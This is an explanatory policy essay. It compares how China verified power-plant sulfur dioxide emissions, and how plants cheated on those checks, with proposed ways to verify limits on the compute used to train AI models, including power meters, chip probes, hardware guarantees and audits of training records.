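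Fear of AI-assisted attacks led Washington to review models before release, not to limit their size. When it began to ease the controls on Anthropic, it let a group of American organizations use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, before it let the public use Fable 5 again. Governments that fear such attacks may want stronger AI to defend themselves, so an accident involving hackers could increase demand for large training runs. A compute limit would gain more support if governments feared losing control of AI systems, because then a country could not make itself safer by building more powerful AI.

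### Agreements between states

Under the 11th Plan, the central government could punish a province that protected its own polluters. No authority has that power over the United States and China. If the two agreed on a compute limit, each would have to enforce it against companies it wanted to succeed, and might gain by letting them cheat.

Treaties rely instead on what the parties can do to one another. A country that believes the other side is cheating can stop complying too. The United States withdrew from a treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it. Countries can also restrict trade. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, bans its members from trading controlled chemicals with countries that have not joined. Governments could restrict trade in AI chips in the same way, though this would put less pressure on a country that made its own.

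Some treaties allow an international body to report violations. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported Iran to the United Nations Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions later that year. This would not work against the United States or China, because either can veto the Council's decisions. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute offers a partial substitute by requiring both American and Chinese inspectors to approve medium-sized training runs in advance. Either side could then block a run it knew about, but against a secret run it could only threaten to resume its own training. That threat would deter cheating only if violations were discovered before the cheating side gained a decisive lead.

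## Measuring emissions and checking local reports

Chinese officials could measure a power plant's SO2 emissions in the chimney or calculate them from the coal the plant burned and the equipment it ran. Under the 11th Plan, the government made large plants install chimney monitors, but its inspectors distrusted local readings and calculated the official result mostly from coal and equipment records. Both methods left room for cheating, and the inspectors had their own reasons to accept favorable results.

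An authority enforcing a compute limit would face much the same choice. It could rely on readings from machines that the developer controls, or calculate compute use from other records.

### How a stack monitor works

*Air pollution emissions from Chinese power plants* (Tang, Xue and colleagues, 2020) describes the three parts of a stack monitor, or continuous emissions monitoring system (CEMS). A probe draws gas from the chimney and filters out the dust, an analyzer measures how much SO2 the gas contains, and a computer stores and transmits the readings. Other sensors record the temperature, pressure, speed, moisture and oxygen content of the exhaust. The oxygen reading shows how much air has mixed with the exhaust, since extra air dilutes the SO2 and makes a plant look cleaner than it is.

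The analyzer gives a concentration, in milligrams of SO2 per cubic meter of gas. To turn this into an amount, the operator also needs to know how much gas is leaving the chimney:

SO2 emitted = concentration × gas speed × cross-section of the chimney × time

A large coal-fired boiler produces roughly 10,000 cubic meters of exhaust for each ton of coal, so a plant that burns 200 tons an hour emits about 2 million cubic meters of exhaust an hour. If each cubic meter contains 200 milligrams of SO2, the plant emits 400 kilograms of SO2 an hour, or 2,000 tons over 5,000 hours, which is about a normal year of operation. Recording the gas speed as 20% too low makes the calculated emissions 20% too low, as would the same error in the concentration.

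The readings also depend on how carefully someone installed the system. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), who work for a monitoring company within the state oil group CNOOC, set out the current Chinese rules in *Typical Problems and Intelligent Recognition of Flue Gas Continuous Emissions Monitoring*. The probe needs a straight stretch of duct before and after it, because bends and valves disturb the flow. The sample tube has to stay hot. Otherwise, water condenses inside it and dissolves some of the SO2, so the analyzer reads too low.

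Analyzers drift over time, so operators recalibrate them. They feed in a gas that contains no SO2, then one with a known concentration, and correct the analyzer if it gives the wrong values. This test does not show whether the probe is in the right place or whether the tube leaks. To check for those problems, someone has to measure the exhaust separately with other equipment and compare the results. According to Xu, officials were supposed to do this every quarter under the 11th Plan.

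The monitor sends its readings online to the provincial environmental bureau. At first only officials saw them. From the end of 2013, 14,410 companies had to post hourly readings on public websites run by the provinces (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018, *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*).

Some readings always go missing, and the rules for replacing them can create a loophole. The national standard, *HJ/T 75-2007* (2007), fills a gap of up to 24 hours with the average of the nearest valid readings on either side. That is reasonable if an instrument breaks, but a plant could also switch off its scrubber for a night, discard the readings and have clean ones put in their place. Tang and colleagues found that only about 1% of operating hours were missing or zero in 2014–2017, so plants can't have done this on a large scale. That figure excludes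 gaps of more than five days, which they treated as shutdowns. Those gaps made up 17% of the time in 2015, close to the 19% downtime in official statistics, which suggests that most of them really were shutdowns.

### From 400 monitors to nearly every coal plant

A 2004 survey found about 400 stack monitors at 180 coal-fired power plants, but only 20% of the monitors worked normally. Local environmental bureaus generally refused to accept the data and recognized only one monitor as a credible basis for charging the emission fee. China had 60 scrubbers at the end of that year, which means many of the monitors must have been on stacks with no scrubber to check.

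The expense of monitoring does not explain the poor results. At one plant that Xu studied, two monitors cost about $132,000, or 0.5% of what the plant had paid for its scrubbers. In the United States, a single set generally cost more than half a million dollars, according to an Environmental Protection Agency cost model. Xu says the cheaper Chinese equipment may have been of lower quality. Plants also had little reason to maintain monitors whose readings nobody used.

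In 2007 the environmental agency required the largest polluters to install and operate monitors. The state-owned power company that had bought no scrubbers before the 11th Plan had bought no monitors either, its environmental director told Wang. *Continuous emission monitoring systems at power plants in China* (Zhang and Schreifels, 2011) found that most coal-fired plants had monitors in operation by 2010, that many plants followed the main rules, and that local officials inspected them from time to time. But local bureaus often took too little part in the first tests of a new monitor, differed widely in how they used the data, and lacked the staff for thorough inspections.

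By 2014–2017, plants with monitors made up 96–98% of China's thermal power capacity, and the rest had boilers too small for the rule to apply. The country had only about 2,700 thermal power plants in 2015, so a few thousand instruments were enough to cover nearly the whole industry.

Once a monitor was connected online to the provincial bureau, officials accepted its readings and could use them to charge emission fees. The readings also showed when a scrubber was running, which mattered because fines now depended on the scrubber's operation rate. Stoerk links the improvement in compliance after 2008 to better monitoring, but people in the industry told Xu that they still did not fully trust the data.

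The monitors were also poorly suited to checking a target in tons. China's emission standards limit the concentration of SO2 in the exhaust, so plants and officials cared less about the flow of gas. Even in 2014–2017, between 30% and 43% of the samples had no flow reading. Tang and colleagues used the monitors to produce the first emissions inventory for China's power plants to include systematic measurements, but they had to replace the measured flow with a standard volume of gas per ton of coal, multiplied by each plant's recorded coal use.

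### Central verification

Beijing began checking the provinces' figures in 2007 because it believed that local officials were falsifying them on a large scale. The central inspectors decided to use local monitoring data as little as possible. Wang's interviewees described a calculation that, for SO2, went roughly as follows:

1. Start with the province's earlier emissions.
2. Add the SO2 from any increase in coal use. Inspectors multiplied the extra coal by an emission factor, the amount of SO2 they expected from each ton.
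3. Subtract a credit for each new scrubber, based on how much SO2 it should remove and how many hours it had run.
4. Subtract a credit for each plant or factory that had closed, based on what it used to emit.

Suppose a province starts at 1 million tons of SO2 and then burns 10 million more tons of coal. At 16 kilograms of SO2 per ton of coal, that adds 160,000 tons. If inspectors accept cuts of 200,000 tons from scrubbers and 60,000 tons from closures, the new total is 900,000 tons, a 10% cut. The calculation doesn't use measurements of SO2 in chimneys, although a monitor might help show how long a scrubber had run.

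Central researchers told Wang that they used data on coal sales because they considered it more reliable than readings from individual factories. Both the buyer and the seller keep records of a sale, so neither can easily change the figure alone. However, *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China* lists coal use among the figures that Chinese officials have misreported.

Inspectors estimated new water pollution partly from a city's reported economic growth, which local leaders tended to exaggerate. A mayor who inflated the growth figure therefore had to find more pollution to cut. Coal figures lacked this correction, because a leader with targets for both energy and sulfur would want reported coal use to be low.

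The emission factors seem to have been about right on average. *India Is Overtaking China as the World's Largest Emitter*, a satellite study, found that China and India both emitted about 12–16 kilograms of SO2 per ton of coal in 2005–2007, largely consistent with the values researchers were already using. Factors that are right on average can still be unfair to a particular place, and many local governments complained that they were too strict. Interviewees expected Beijing to adjust the factors for the next plan, probably without telling the public.

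Credits for emission cuts were easier to abuse. Wang's interviewees had seen factories reopen after local officials received credit for closing them, and closure lists that included plants shut long before. To avoid giving credit for idle scrubbers, inspectors asked for documents on their efficiency, hours of service and energy use. Some interviewees thought this worked, while others doubted that any such check could keep out false data.

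### A material balance for one plant

At a single plant the same reasoning takes the form of a material balance, which follows the sulfur from the coal to the chimney:

SO2 emitted = coal burned × sulfur content × 2 × (1 − removal efficiency × operation rate)

The factor of 2 is there because an atom of sulfur weighs about as much as the two atoms of oxygen it combines with, so a ton of sulfur makes two tons of SO2. The removal efficiency is the share of the SO2 that the scrubber catches while it is on, and the operation rate is the share of generating time that the scrubber is on.

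Suppose a plant burns 1 million tons of coal with 1% sulfur. The coal contains 10,000 tons of sulfur, which makes 20,000 tons of SO2, and the plant's scrubber catches 90% of that SO2.

| | Scrubber on 90% of the time | Scrubber on 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| SO2 produced | 20,000 tons | 20,000 tons |
| SO2 removed | 16,200 tons | 10,800 tons |
| SO2 emitted | 3,800 tons | 9,200 tons |
| Limestone used | About 26,000 tons | About 17,000 tons |
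| Gypsum produced | About 44,000 tons | About 29,000 tons |

A plant that claims to run its scrubber 90% of the time but runs it only 60% of the time therefore emits almost two and a half times what it reports. The calculation leaves out the small share of sulfur that stays in the ash. If that share were 15%, every figure in the table would be 15% lower, but the ratio between the two columns would be the same.

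An inspector can use the last two rows to test the claim. Most Chinese scrubbers spray the exhaust with a mixture of crushed limestone and water, which reacts with the SO2 to form gypsum, a building material. Removing a ton of SO2 takes about 1.6 tons of limestone and leaves about 2.7 tons of gypsum. If the plant had bought only 17,000 tons of limestone, its scrubber could not have removed 16,200 tons of SO2, even if its monitor had recorded that amount.

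The sulfur content is harder to check. Chinese plants often had to burn whatever coal they could get, and its sulfur content varied so much that a false figure was difficult to spot. Xu visited a plant in 2008 whose scrubber was designed for coal with 0.84% sulfur but which was burning coal with more than 2%. An inspector who used the design figure would have missed more than half of the SO2 the coal produced. That plant coped by adding more limestone. Others had built scrubbers that were too small, because managers had understated the sulfur in their coal for years and used the same false figure to order the equipment. A few later had to rebuild the scrubber's main tower, its most expensive part.

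### Cheating at the plants

In Jiangsu, a coastal province with a relatively good environmental record, plants reported from 2006 to mid-2007 that their scrubbers ran more than 90% of the time. Later checks found that the figure was about 60%. Xu thinks the checkers probably used records of limestone, gypsum and electricity.

The scrubbers also worked badly when they were on. At the normal efficiency of 90%, running 60% of the time would have removed 54% of the SO2, but Jiangsu's plants with scrubbers removed only about a third in the first few months of 2007. The official removal rate for all plants with scrubbers in China that year was 73.2%. An independent study estimated that the power sector emitted 16.4 million tons of SO2 in 2007, 43% more than the official 11.5 million.

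Some plants tampered with the monitors. In 2008 the authorities caught three that had capped the concentrations their monitors could report, so the readings looked normal however dirty the exhaust was. Other plants sent exhaust around the scrubber through a duct meant for emergencies, and the authorities penalized six for this in 2007 and 2008. Inspections did not always catch violations, because many plants could bring a scrubber from a standstill to full power in half an hour, so a plant with a little warning could pass. Some plants also bribed the inspectors.

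Officials told Wang that companies had begun to sell software that generated realistic false readings. Environmental bureaus responded by asking some factories to raise or lower production and checking whether the readings changed as expected. If they did not, the bureau had reason to suspect that the readings were false.

The Jiangsu plants seem to have changed their behavior abruptly. According to the province's environmental department, most scrubbers ran more than 90% of the time and removed more than 90% of the SO2 after July 2007. Such a fast improvement was possible because the scrubbers were already installed and only had to be switched on, and the province had just given plants a reason to run them by raising its emission fee. But the department had its own target to meet. Wang reports that when Beijing warned in mid-2007 that provinces were falling behind, many local governments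 announced such sudden progress that central officials did not believe them.

A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was also skeptical, concluding in August 2008 that Chinese plants were installing scrubbers but did not appear to be turning them on. Satellites recorded a fall in SO2 over northern China in 2008, which suggests that many plants had started using their scrubbers by then, though it can't show what happened in Jiangsu.

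### The checkers' own stake in success

Central inspectors could risk offending a province, but they worked for the ministry responsible for the national target, and China would miss that target if they rejected too many claims. Wang therefore suspects that inspectors sometimes ignored problems they could see, in addition to missing others for lack of time and staff.

The handling of a national pollution census supports this suspicion. In 2010 the ministry announced that the census had put the 2007 total for chemical oxygen demand, the plan's measure of water pollution, at 30.3 million tons. The ministry had earlier reported 13.8 million. The difference was more than ten times the cut the plan required. Officials kept the same targets and continued to judge progress by the old figures. They had a good reason, because switching measures halfway through would have made it hard to compare 2010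 with 2005. Keeping the old figures was also convenient, since China then reported meeting the target.

Zhang (2017), in *Implementation of Pollution Control Targets in China*, assessed central verification using official documents and interviews with environmental officials and industry representatives. Zhang found that verification appears to have reduced overreporting, improved local monitoring and enforcement, and deterred some violations, because both national and local inspectors visited more often.

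But verification took a lot of money and staff, outsiders had little chance to check it, and the data remained poor. Central officials had wide, unsupervised discretion over which claims to accept. Zhang concludes that verification seems to have become essentially a "numbers game" over time. Local officials came to distrust Beijing as much as Beijing distrusted them, which is understandable if a province's result depended partly on what an inspector chose to allow. Zhang considers the centralized approach arguably ineffective against China's long-standing weak enforcement.

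That verdict may be too severe for sulfur dioxide. Inspectors counted real plant closures and real scrubbers, which removed SO2 when they worked, and satellites confirm that the gas eventually declined in much of the country. The verdict is more convincing for the exact totals. A method that depends on so many negotiable credits can show that a province has done a lot, but not whether it cut emissions by 9% or 11%.

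### Monitors compared with satellites

When China tightened its limits on power plants in July 2014, monitors were almost everywhere, so Karplus and colleagues could use the change to test them. In most areas the maximum allowed concentration of SO2 fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic meter. In "key regions", the crowded and polluted areas around cities such as Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, it fell to 50.

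They collected readings from 256 plants in four provinces between November 2013 and July 2016. After the deadline, the average concentration that monitors recorded fell by 13.9%. They checked whether the fall was real using the same NASA instrument that Stoerk had used. Because a satellite cannot separate one plant's emissions from those of nearby plants, they kept only the 35 plants that each made up at least half of the power capacity within 35 kilometers.

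| | Change in monitor readings | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|
| Most areas (new limit 200) | −32.5% | −20.8% |
| Key regions (new limit 50) | −50.9% | +0.4% |

The two data sources agree fairly well in most areas. The satellite should show a smaller fall because it also detects SO2 from other emitters nearby. When Karplus and colleagues kept only plants with at least 70% of the local capacity, the declines were almost identical, at about 27%.

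In the key regions, the monitors recorded a much larger fall in SO2 than elsewhere, but the satellite recorded none. The satellite estimate is precise enough that a fall of more than about 19% is unlikely. If the satellite had detected the same share of the monitors' decline as it did elsewhere, it would have shown a fall of about a third. Factories near the plants do not explain the difference, since their own monitors showed no significant change.

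Karplus and colleagues think that some plants falsified or selectively left out data. Plants in key regions tended to report much better compliance after a few weeks of missing readings, which did not happen elsewhere. Plants could also have shifted production to dirtier boilers that had no monitors. The evidence is only suggestive, because key regions supplied only about a fifth of the observations and the monitors' 50.9% is a rough estimate.

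Many plants in these regions also reported exceeding the new limit. The share of hours in which they reported meeting it fell from 100% to about 50% after the deadline, so cheating was far from universal. Cheating seems to have been most common where the limit was hardest to meet.

Calculated emissions can also be higher than monitors indicate. Zhang, Bo and colleagues (2019), in *Benefits of current and future policies on emissions*, used monitor data to estimate that coal-fired power plants emitted 1.32 million tons of SO2 in 2015. Their earlier method, which did not use the monitors, gave a figure about four times as high. They believe older estimates understated how much pollution controls had improved. Low monitor readings could account for part of the gap, but satellite data support a large fall in emissions. Across all uses of coal in China, SO2 per ton dropped by about 80% after 2007.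 The accuracy of a material balance depends on the assumed removal efficiency, which was probably too high in 2007 and, in the older estimates, too low by 2015.

### Automatic stations in cities

The clearest evidence on what automation can do comes from a different kind of monitor, the fixed stations that measure the air people breathe in cities. For years, local staff helped report the results. China then automated the stations, on different days in different cities. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) made 654 separate comparisons of reported pollution just before and just after the switches.

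When a city changed its monitoring equipment, reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometers across, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. Changing the equipment could not have made the air worse, so the old reports must have been about a quarter too low on average. Greenstone and colleagues also report that poorer and more polluted cities had understated the most. Online searches for face masks and air filters increased after the switch, which suggests that residents had not known how bad the air was.

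Automation prevents people from altering readings before they are reported, but they can still influence the air that the instruments measure. In 2009 the head of Beijing's monitoring center admitted that the city closed construction sites near its stations when it expected to miss its daily air quality target. Wang's interviewees also described officials moving monitors into parks, away from traffic.

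The same problem is worse for monitors in chimneys, because the company that would be penalized for a high reading owns the plant, the fuel and usually the monitor. The 35% figure therefore shows how much automation can reduce false reporting when the main weakness is the person who fills in the form. It may not apply to chimney monitors, which could be easier to cheat.

### False data after the 11th Plan

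During the 11th Plan a company risked very little by falsifying data. Wang says the fines were so low that they "practically invite falsification", and contrasts them with the criminal penalties in American law. Karplus and colleagues note that the penalties for false data were historically lower than those for exceeding the emission standard, so a plant that could not meet the standard was better off falsifying its data than reporting the violation.

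China has since increased its penalties, and companies that delete, distort or forge monitor data can now face heavy fines and criminal punishment, according to Tang and colleagues. Local officials are also supposed to make random inspections at least every quarter and publish the results. *Chinese industrial air pollution emissions* describes further checks in which officials compare plants to find unusual readings.

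Falsification has not stopped. In 2026, Cao, Lu and colleagues still listed it among the typical problems with Chinese stack monitors, along with poor installation and neglected maintenance. Many companies now pay a specialist firm to look after their monitors, which brings in expertise but also involves another party whose income depends on the polluter. More than 53,000 people in China worked on remote inspections in 2023, and in 2024 the environment ministry called for better data and closer supervision of monitoring.

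Several places, including Tianjin, Hebei and Jiangsu, have also begun to meter the electricity that pollution controls use. A scrubber's large pumps and fans use about 1% of a plant's output, or around 3 megawatts at a 300-megawatt plant. If the boiler is running and the pumps are drawing no power, the scrubber is off. Inspectors can check this without entering the plant. But a plant could run its pumps without enough limestone, and other equipment may share the meter.

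Real-time monitoring showed officials when a scrubber was running, which they could not learn from coal records. Coal purchases show how much SO2 a plant could have produced in a year, but not whether its manager switched the scrubber off every night. Xu also sees continuous monitors as a way to decide where to send inspectors, because they flag plants that may be breaking the rules. Sensors and satellites can do this cheaply too, but their readings are often not accurate enough to justify a penalty, so someone still has to visit.

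Monitor readings could not be trusted on their own. In Jiangsu, the false operation rates came to light only when someone compared them with other data, and in the key regions, researchers found the discrepancy only when they looked at satellite images. To hide an idle scrubber from all of these checks, a manager has to falsify the monitor readings, limestone delivery records, gypsum sales records and electricity bills so that they all agree. Suppliers and the grid company hold copies of some of those records, and the manager has no control over the satellite.

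## Metering computation in declared data centers

A declared data center is a computing site whose existence and owner are known to the authority enforcing a limit. Inspectors can visit it and attach instruments, as Chinese officials did at power plants. Smokestack monitors at those plants measured sulfur dioxide directly, but no instrument yet measures the FLOP used to train a particular model. Existing instruments, and those researchers have designed, measure something that accompanies training, such as electricity use, and inspectors would have to estimate the FLOP from that.

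Like the Chinese plants that hosted their own SO2 monitors, a company running a data center would host the meter and have a reason to interfere with it. Its readings would be harder to interpret, because a busy chip may be training a model, answering users or forecasting the weather, while a high SO2 reading meant pollution whatever the plant was doing. Developers also treat their computing records as trade secrets, whereas Chinese plants eventually had to publish their readings.

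*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides verification at known sites into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that the declared work was what the developer claimed, and that the chips did nothing else.

| Instrument | What it measures | Sign of training | Main cost | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site power meter | Total power, several times a second | A rise and fall about once a second | Modest equipment | Tested on simulated data |
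| Probe on a chip's power cable | Current, millions of times a second | A brief dip when the model updates | Access to the chips and staff on site | Tested on one real chip |
| Chip's own counters | Power, temperature, speed and traffic | A pattern across several counters | Almost nothing | Counters in use; detection tested |
| Signed reports from secured chips | Whatever the designers choose | Depends on the design | New or modified hardware | Designed |
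| Network tap | Data passing between chips | Large, regular exchanges among many chips | Equipment on internal networks | Designed |
| Cloud provider's report | Chips rented, and for how long | Weeks of steady use of many linked chips | Paperwork | Billing records exist; reports proposed |
| Re-running samples | Whether recorded steps give the recorded result | The training record itself | Extra computing | Tested on small models |

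### Electricity meters

During training, thousands of chips calculate at high power, then slow down while they exchange results before the next step, so a site's power use rises and falls regularly, about once a second. Serving users doesn't produce this regular pattern, because requests start and finish at different times.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a way to find this rhythm with a single meter outside the operator's control. Their program divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and works out how strong each frequency is in each frame. It then picks one frequency per frame so as to get the highest possible score:

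score = average over all frames of (strength of the chosen frequency − size of the jump from the previous frame)

Strength is the logarithm of the ratio of the power at that frequency to the typical level in the frame. The program subtracts one point for every sixteenth of a cycle per second that the frequency jumps. This penalty is small for a rhythm that drifts, as a real one does when an overheating chip slows down all the others, but large for one that jumps at random. The program reports training if the score is above a threshold.

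On simulated data, this method detected at least 96% of training runs at sites that claimed to be mainly serving users. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% when it drifted moderately. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, so an ordinary billing meter would not work, because it typically records averages over 15 minutes or more.

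The program also raised a false alarm in 1% of five-minute periods, or about three times a day at an innocent site. An inspector would do better to judge a whole day of readings at once.

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of hiding a training run from the program, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per step worked. At its most effective, it hid training in 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the program detected at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale training, this method also required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. A developer that hid a run this way would get a weaker model from the same chips, which is partly what a compute limit is meant to achieve.

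All these results come from a model of a data center's power use, and nobody has repeated them at a real site. Other equipment with a regular cycle can set off the detector. A large enough battery between the chips and the meter would hide the rhythm completely. Operators also have an innocent reason to smooth their load, because the swings cause problems for the grid. An authority could require that its meter sit between the chips and any battery.

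Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and took 10 million readings a second. They recorded 17 language models both training and answering prompts, as well as 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training, answering prompts and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had no earlier recordings of. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power at the end of each step, when the chip adjusts the model's parameters.

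Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. After they gave the software examples of the other disguises, it detected three of the four almost every time. It often missed the fourth until they added a rule designed to spot the parameter update.

Probes of this kind require access to the hardware and probably inspectors on site, but an authority could probe a random sample of chips rather than every one. If a tenth of a site's chips were secretly used for training, a random sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one of those chips, provided the operator could not move the work elsewhere first.

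### A 100-megawatt site that trains and serves

A site that draws 100 megawatts has about 60,000 chips if each chip accounts for about 1.7 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, servers and network. If the chips are H100s running at 40% utilization, as in the earlier example, together they can do about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP a second, or 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a 30-day month.

This ceiling is useful for enforcing a loose limit. Even if every chip trained one model, the site would need about 16 months to reach the 10^27 FLOP that Aguirre proposes as a maximum. With chips twice as efficient, it would need eight months. The ceiling would barely help enforce the limit of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty, which the site could reach in 12 hours.

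Now suppose the operator says that a third of the chips train models and the rest serve users.

| Question | What one power meter can show |
|---|---|
| How much computing could the site have done? | A ceiling, if inspectors know which chips it has |
| Did any large training run take place? | Probably, from the rhythm |
| Did training use a third of the chips or two-thirds? | Only a rough indication |
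| How much compute went into each model? | Nothing |
| Did a run continue from an earlier model? | Nothing |
| Was the model a chatbot or a weather forecaster? | Nothing |

The operator has already declared some training, so detecting the regular power swings between training steps proves little. A bigger run causes bigger swings, but their size also depends on the model and the machines. People use chatbots less at night, so if the load stays flat around the clock, other work is filling the gap. That work may be training or routine jobs that the operator saves for quiet hours.

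A mix of older and newer chips makes even the ceiling uncertain, because the same electricity produces less computation on an old chip. The authority could ask the operator to keep training and serving in separate halls, each with its own meter. Power use in the serving hall should then show no regular rhythm. Separate meters might still miss much of a reinforcement learning run, because generating attempts at a task is the same kind of work as serving users.

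### Counters and signed reports from the chips

AI chips already record their own activity. Nvidia's management software reports power, temperature, clock speed and data traffic, and reading these counters adds almost no overhead. Gargiulo and Kulp describe a test by Rahman and Tajdari (2026) that used the counters to detect training. Accuracy averaged 98.2% across 20 ways of disguising the training, but fell to 42.6% for the hardest one.

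The bigger weakness is that the operator controls the software that reads the counters. The operator could make up the numbers, or replay readings from permitted work during a hidden run. An inspector could test the readings by ordering a change in activity, as Chinese officials did with suspect stack monitors. For example, the inspector could order the operator to pause a particular group of chips, then check that both the counters and an independent power meter registered the drop.

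A signed report is harder to fake. The chip uses a secret key to add a code to each report, which anyone can check against a matching public key. If someone alters the report, the check fails. Nvidia's recent data center chips can already sign statements about the firmware they are running, but not about how much training they have done. A signature also only proves that the report came from the chip. The owner has the chip for years and could open it to extract the key or change what it records.

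*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) is the first of three reports for ARIA, a British research funding agency. It addresses this problem with a design called a flexHEG, which adds a second processor to monitor the AI chip and apply agreed rules. Both sit inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both building this into new chips and adding it to existing ones. In one version, everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the second processor.

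Such a chip could enforce a limit as well as report on it, by halting a run that had used up its allowance, whereas a stack monitor could not shut down a boiler. But flexHEGs are still a design, and it would be hard to stop a determined owner with physical possession of the hardware from tampering with it. Unless retrofitting worked, chips already in use would remain outside the system until their owners replaced them.

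### Chip-security bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, the American bill closest to this idea, aims to stop smuggling to China by checking where chips are rather than what they do. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three ways to comply: inspections, statements by companies, or chips that answer a signal to confirm their location. In November 2026, senators were considering adding the act and two other chip-security bills to the annual defense bill.

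In March, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act, which Rehman quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). The bill would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The department could require stronger mechanisms later, perhaps as late as four years after the bill became law. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections, which would give a smuggler time to prepare, rather than surprise ones.

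Even if it passed, the act would not require metering in American data centers, because it covers only chips abroad. It might still make metering easier later by getting chip makers used to building in features that a government can check. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it. Nvidia has not confirmed this. Confirming a chip's location is also much simpler than measuring the computation used to train a model.

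### Network taps and cloud records

In a large training run, many copies of the model train on different data and combine their adjustments after each step. If the model has a trillion parameters and each adjustment takes two bytes, each copy sends about 2 terabytes per step. Serving users also moves data between chips, but mostly within each small group of chips that holds one copy of the model. Baker and colleagues therefore include network taps, devices that intercept data passing between chips, among their six layers of verification.

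A network tap could show how many chips were working together, which a site's power meter cannot. It could also save some of the data for inspectors to check later. But newer training methods exchange updates much less often, so a large run might be harder to detect. The traffic also contains the model, which developers would be very reluctant to hand over.

Checking cloud providers' billing records is less intrusive. A customer that keeps 10,000 linked chips busy for two months is probably training a model, while one whose use rises and falls with the working day is probably serving users. The records give an upper bound on the customer's FLOP but do not prove what the chips did.

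In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule was still unfinished a year later, when President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for it.

### Re-running samples of a training record

Yonadav Shavit proposed a more direct check in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model from Google DeepMind. It resembles a tax audit:

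1. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the part of a model in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model at regular intervals.
3. Inspectors collect snapshots from randomly chosen chips and ask the developer to show which recorded run each one came from.
4. They repeat short segments of that run and check that the result matches the next saved copy.

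Inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the run. If a share p of the segments is false and inspectors test n segments at random, the chance that they miss every false one is (1 − p)^n. When 1% of the segments are false, about 300 tests give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

For a run of 10^26 FLOP divided into 100,000 equal segments, those tests would take 3 × 10^23 FLOP. They would occupy about 290 H100s for a month at the same 40% utilization. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, they would cost roughly half a million dollars, or 0.3% of the cost of the run.

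Metering is the only instrument here that measures the computation a limit restricts. It records how many training steps a model took and what it started from. If a developer split a training run in two, the second record would begin with a trained model, and inspectors could add the computation from both runs.

An exact match is hard to get, though, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and tiny rounding differences grow over thousands of steps. Inspectors then have to accept results that are only close, which leaves some room for cheating. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, obtained exact matches across three types of Nvidia chip by controlling the rounding. Their largest model had 117 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a trillion-parameter model.

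A perfect record of one run also does not rule out a second, secret run. Shavit's random snapshots help with this, but only if the operator can't interfere with the firmware that takes them. Baker and colleagues suggest adding up the verified work and comparing the sum with the total inferred from power meters, which is equivalent to a power plant's material balance.

Enforcing a strict limit would require a very accurate total. If inspectors at the 100-megawatt site could account for 97% of its capacity, the remaining 3% would allow about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP a month. That is negligible under a limit of 10^27, but almost twice the amount at which MIRI's draft would ban training.

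### Protecting trade secrets

Knowing how much compute a rival used, and how, would help a company copy the rival's methods. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) gives "compute or training information" as an example of what Anthropic considers too commercially sensitive to publish.

A House of Commons committee ran into this problem in late 2026, when it asked Anthropic for the full version of an outside report on how fast AI was accelerating the company's research. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused because the missing details could help other developers, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify" the work. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a reason not to publish information did not justify withholding it from a committee in confidence.

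A regulator could receive compute records in confidence, as tax offices receive company accounts. This is less likely to satisfy a rival government, which might pass what it learned to its own companies. Researchers have proposed technical ways to reveal less:

- **Fingerprints.** The developer gives inspectors a short code calculated from its training record. The code does not reveal the record, but it commits the developer to it, because any later change would produce a different code.
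- **Sealed computers.** Inspectors re-run samples on machines that both sides have examined and that release only a pass or a fail. Nuclear researchers have designed similar devices to confirm that a warhead is real without revealing how it works.
- **Rules inside the chip.** A flexHEG could check compliance itself and report only whether the run stayed within the limit.

All three depend on trusting a piece of equipment. The developer has to trust that the sealed computer leaks nothing, and the inspector has to trust that its output is accurate. Two rival governments would probably want to examine both its design and its manufacturing.

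More detailed measurement also creates more opportunity for spying. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that used electrical or magnetic signals to work out the structure and parameters of AI models. A probe that takes 10 million readings a second might reveal far more than an inspector needs. A meter that takes a few readings a second at the edge of the site gives inspectors less information, but it is a good place to begin because it is much safer for the developer.

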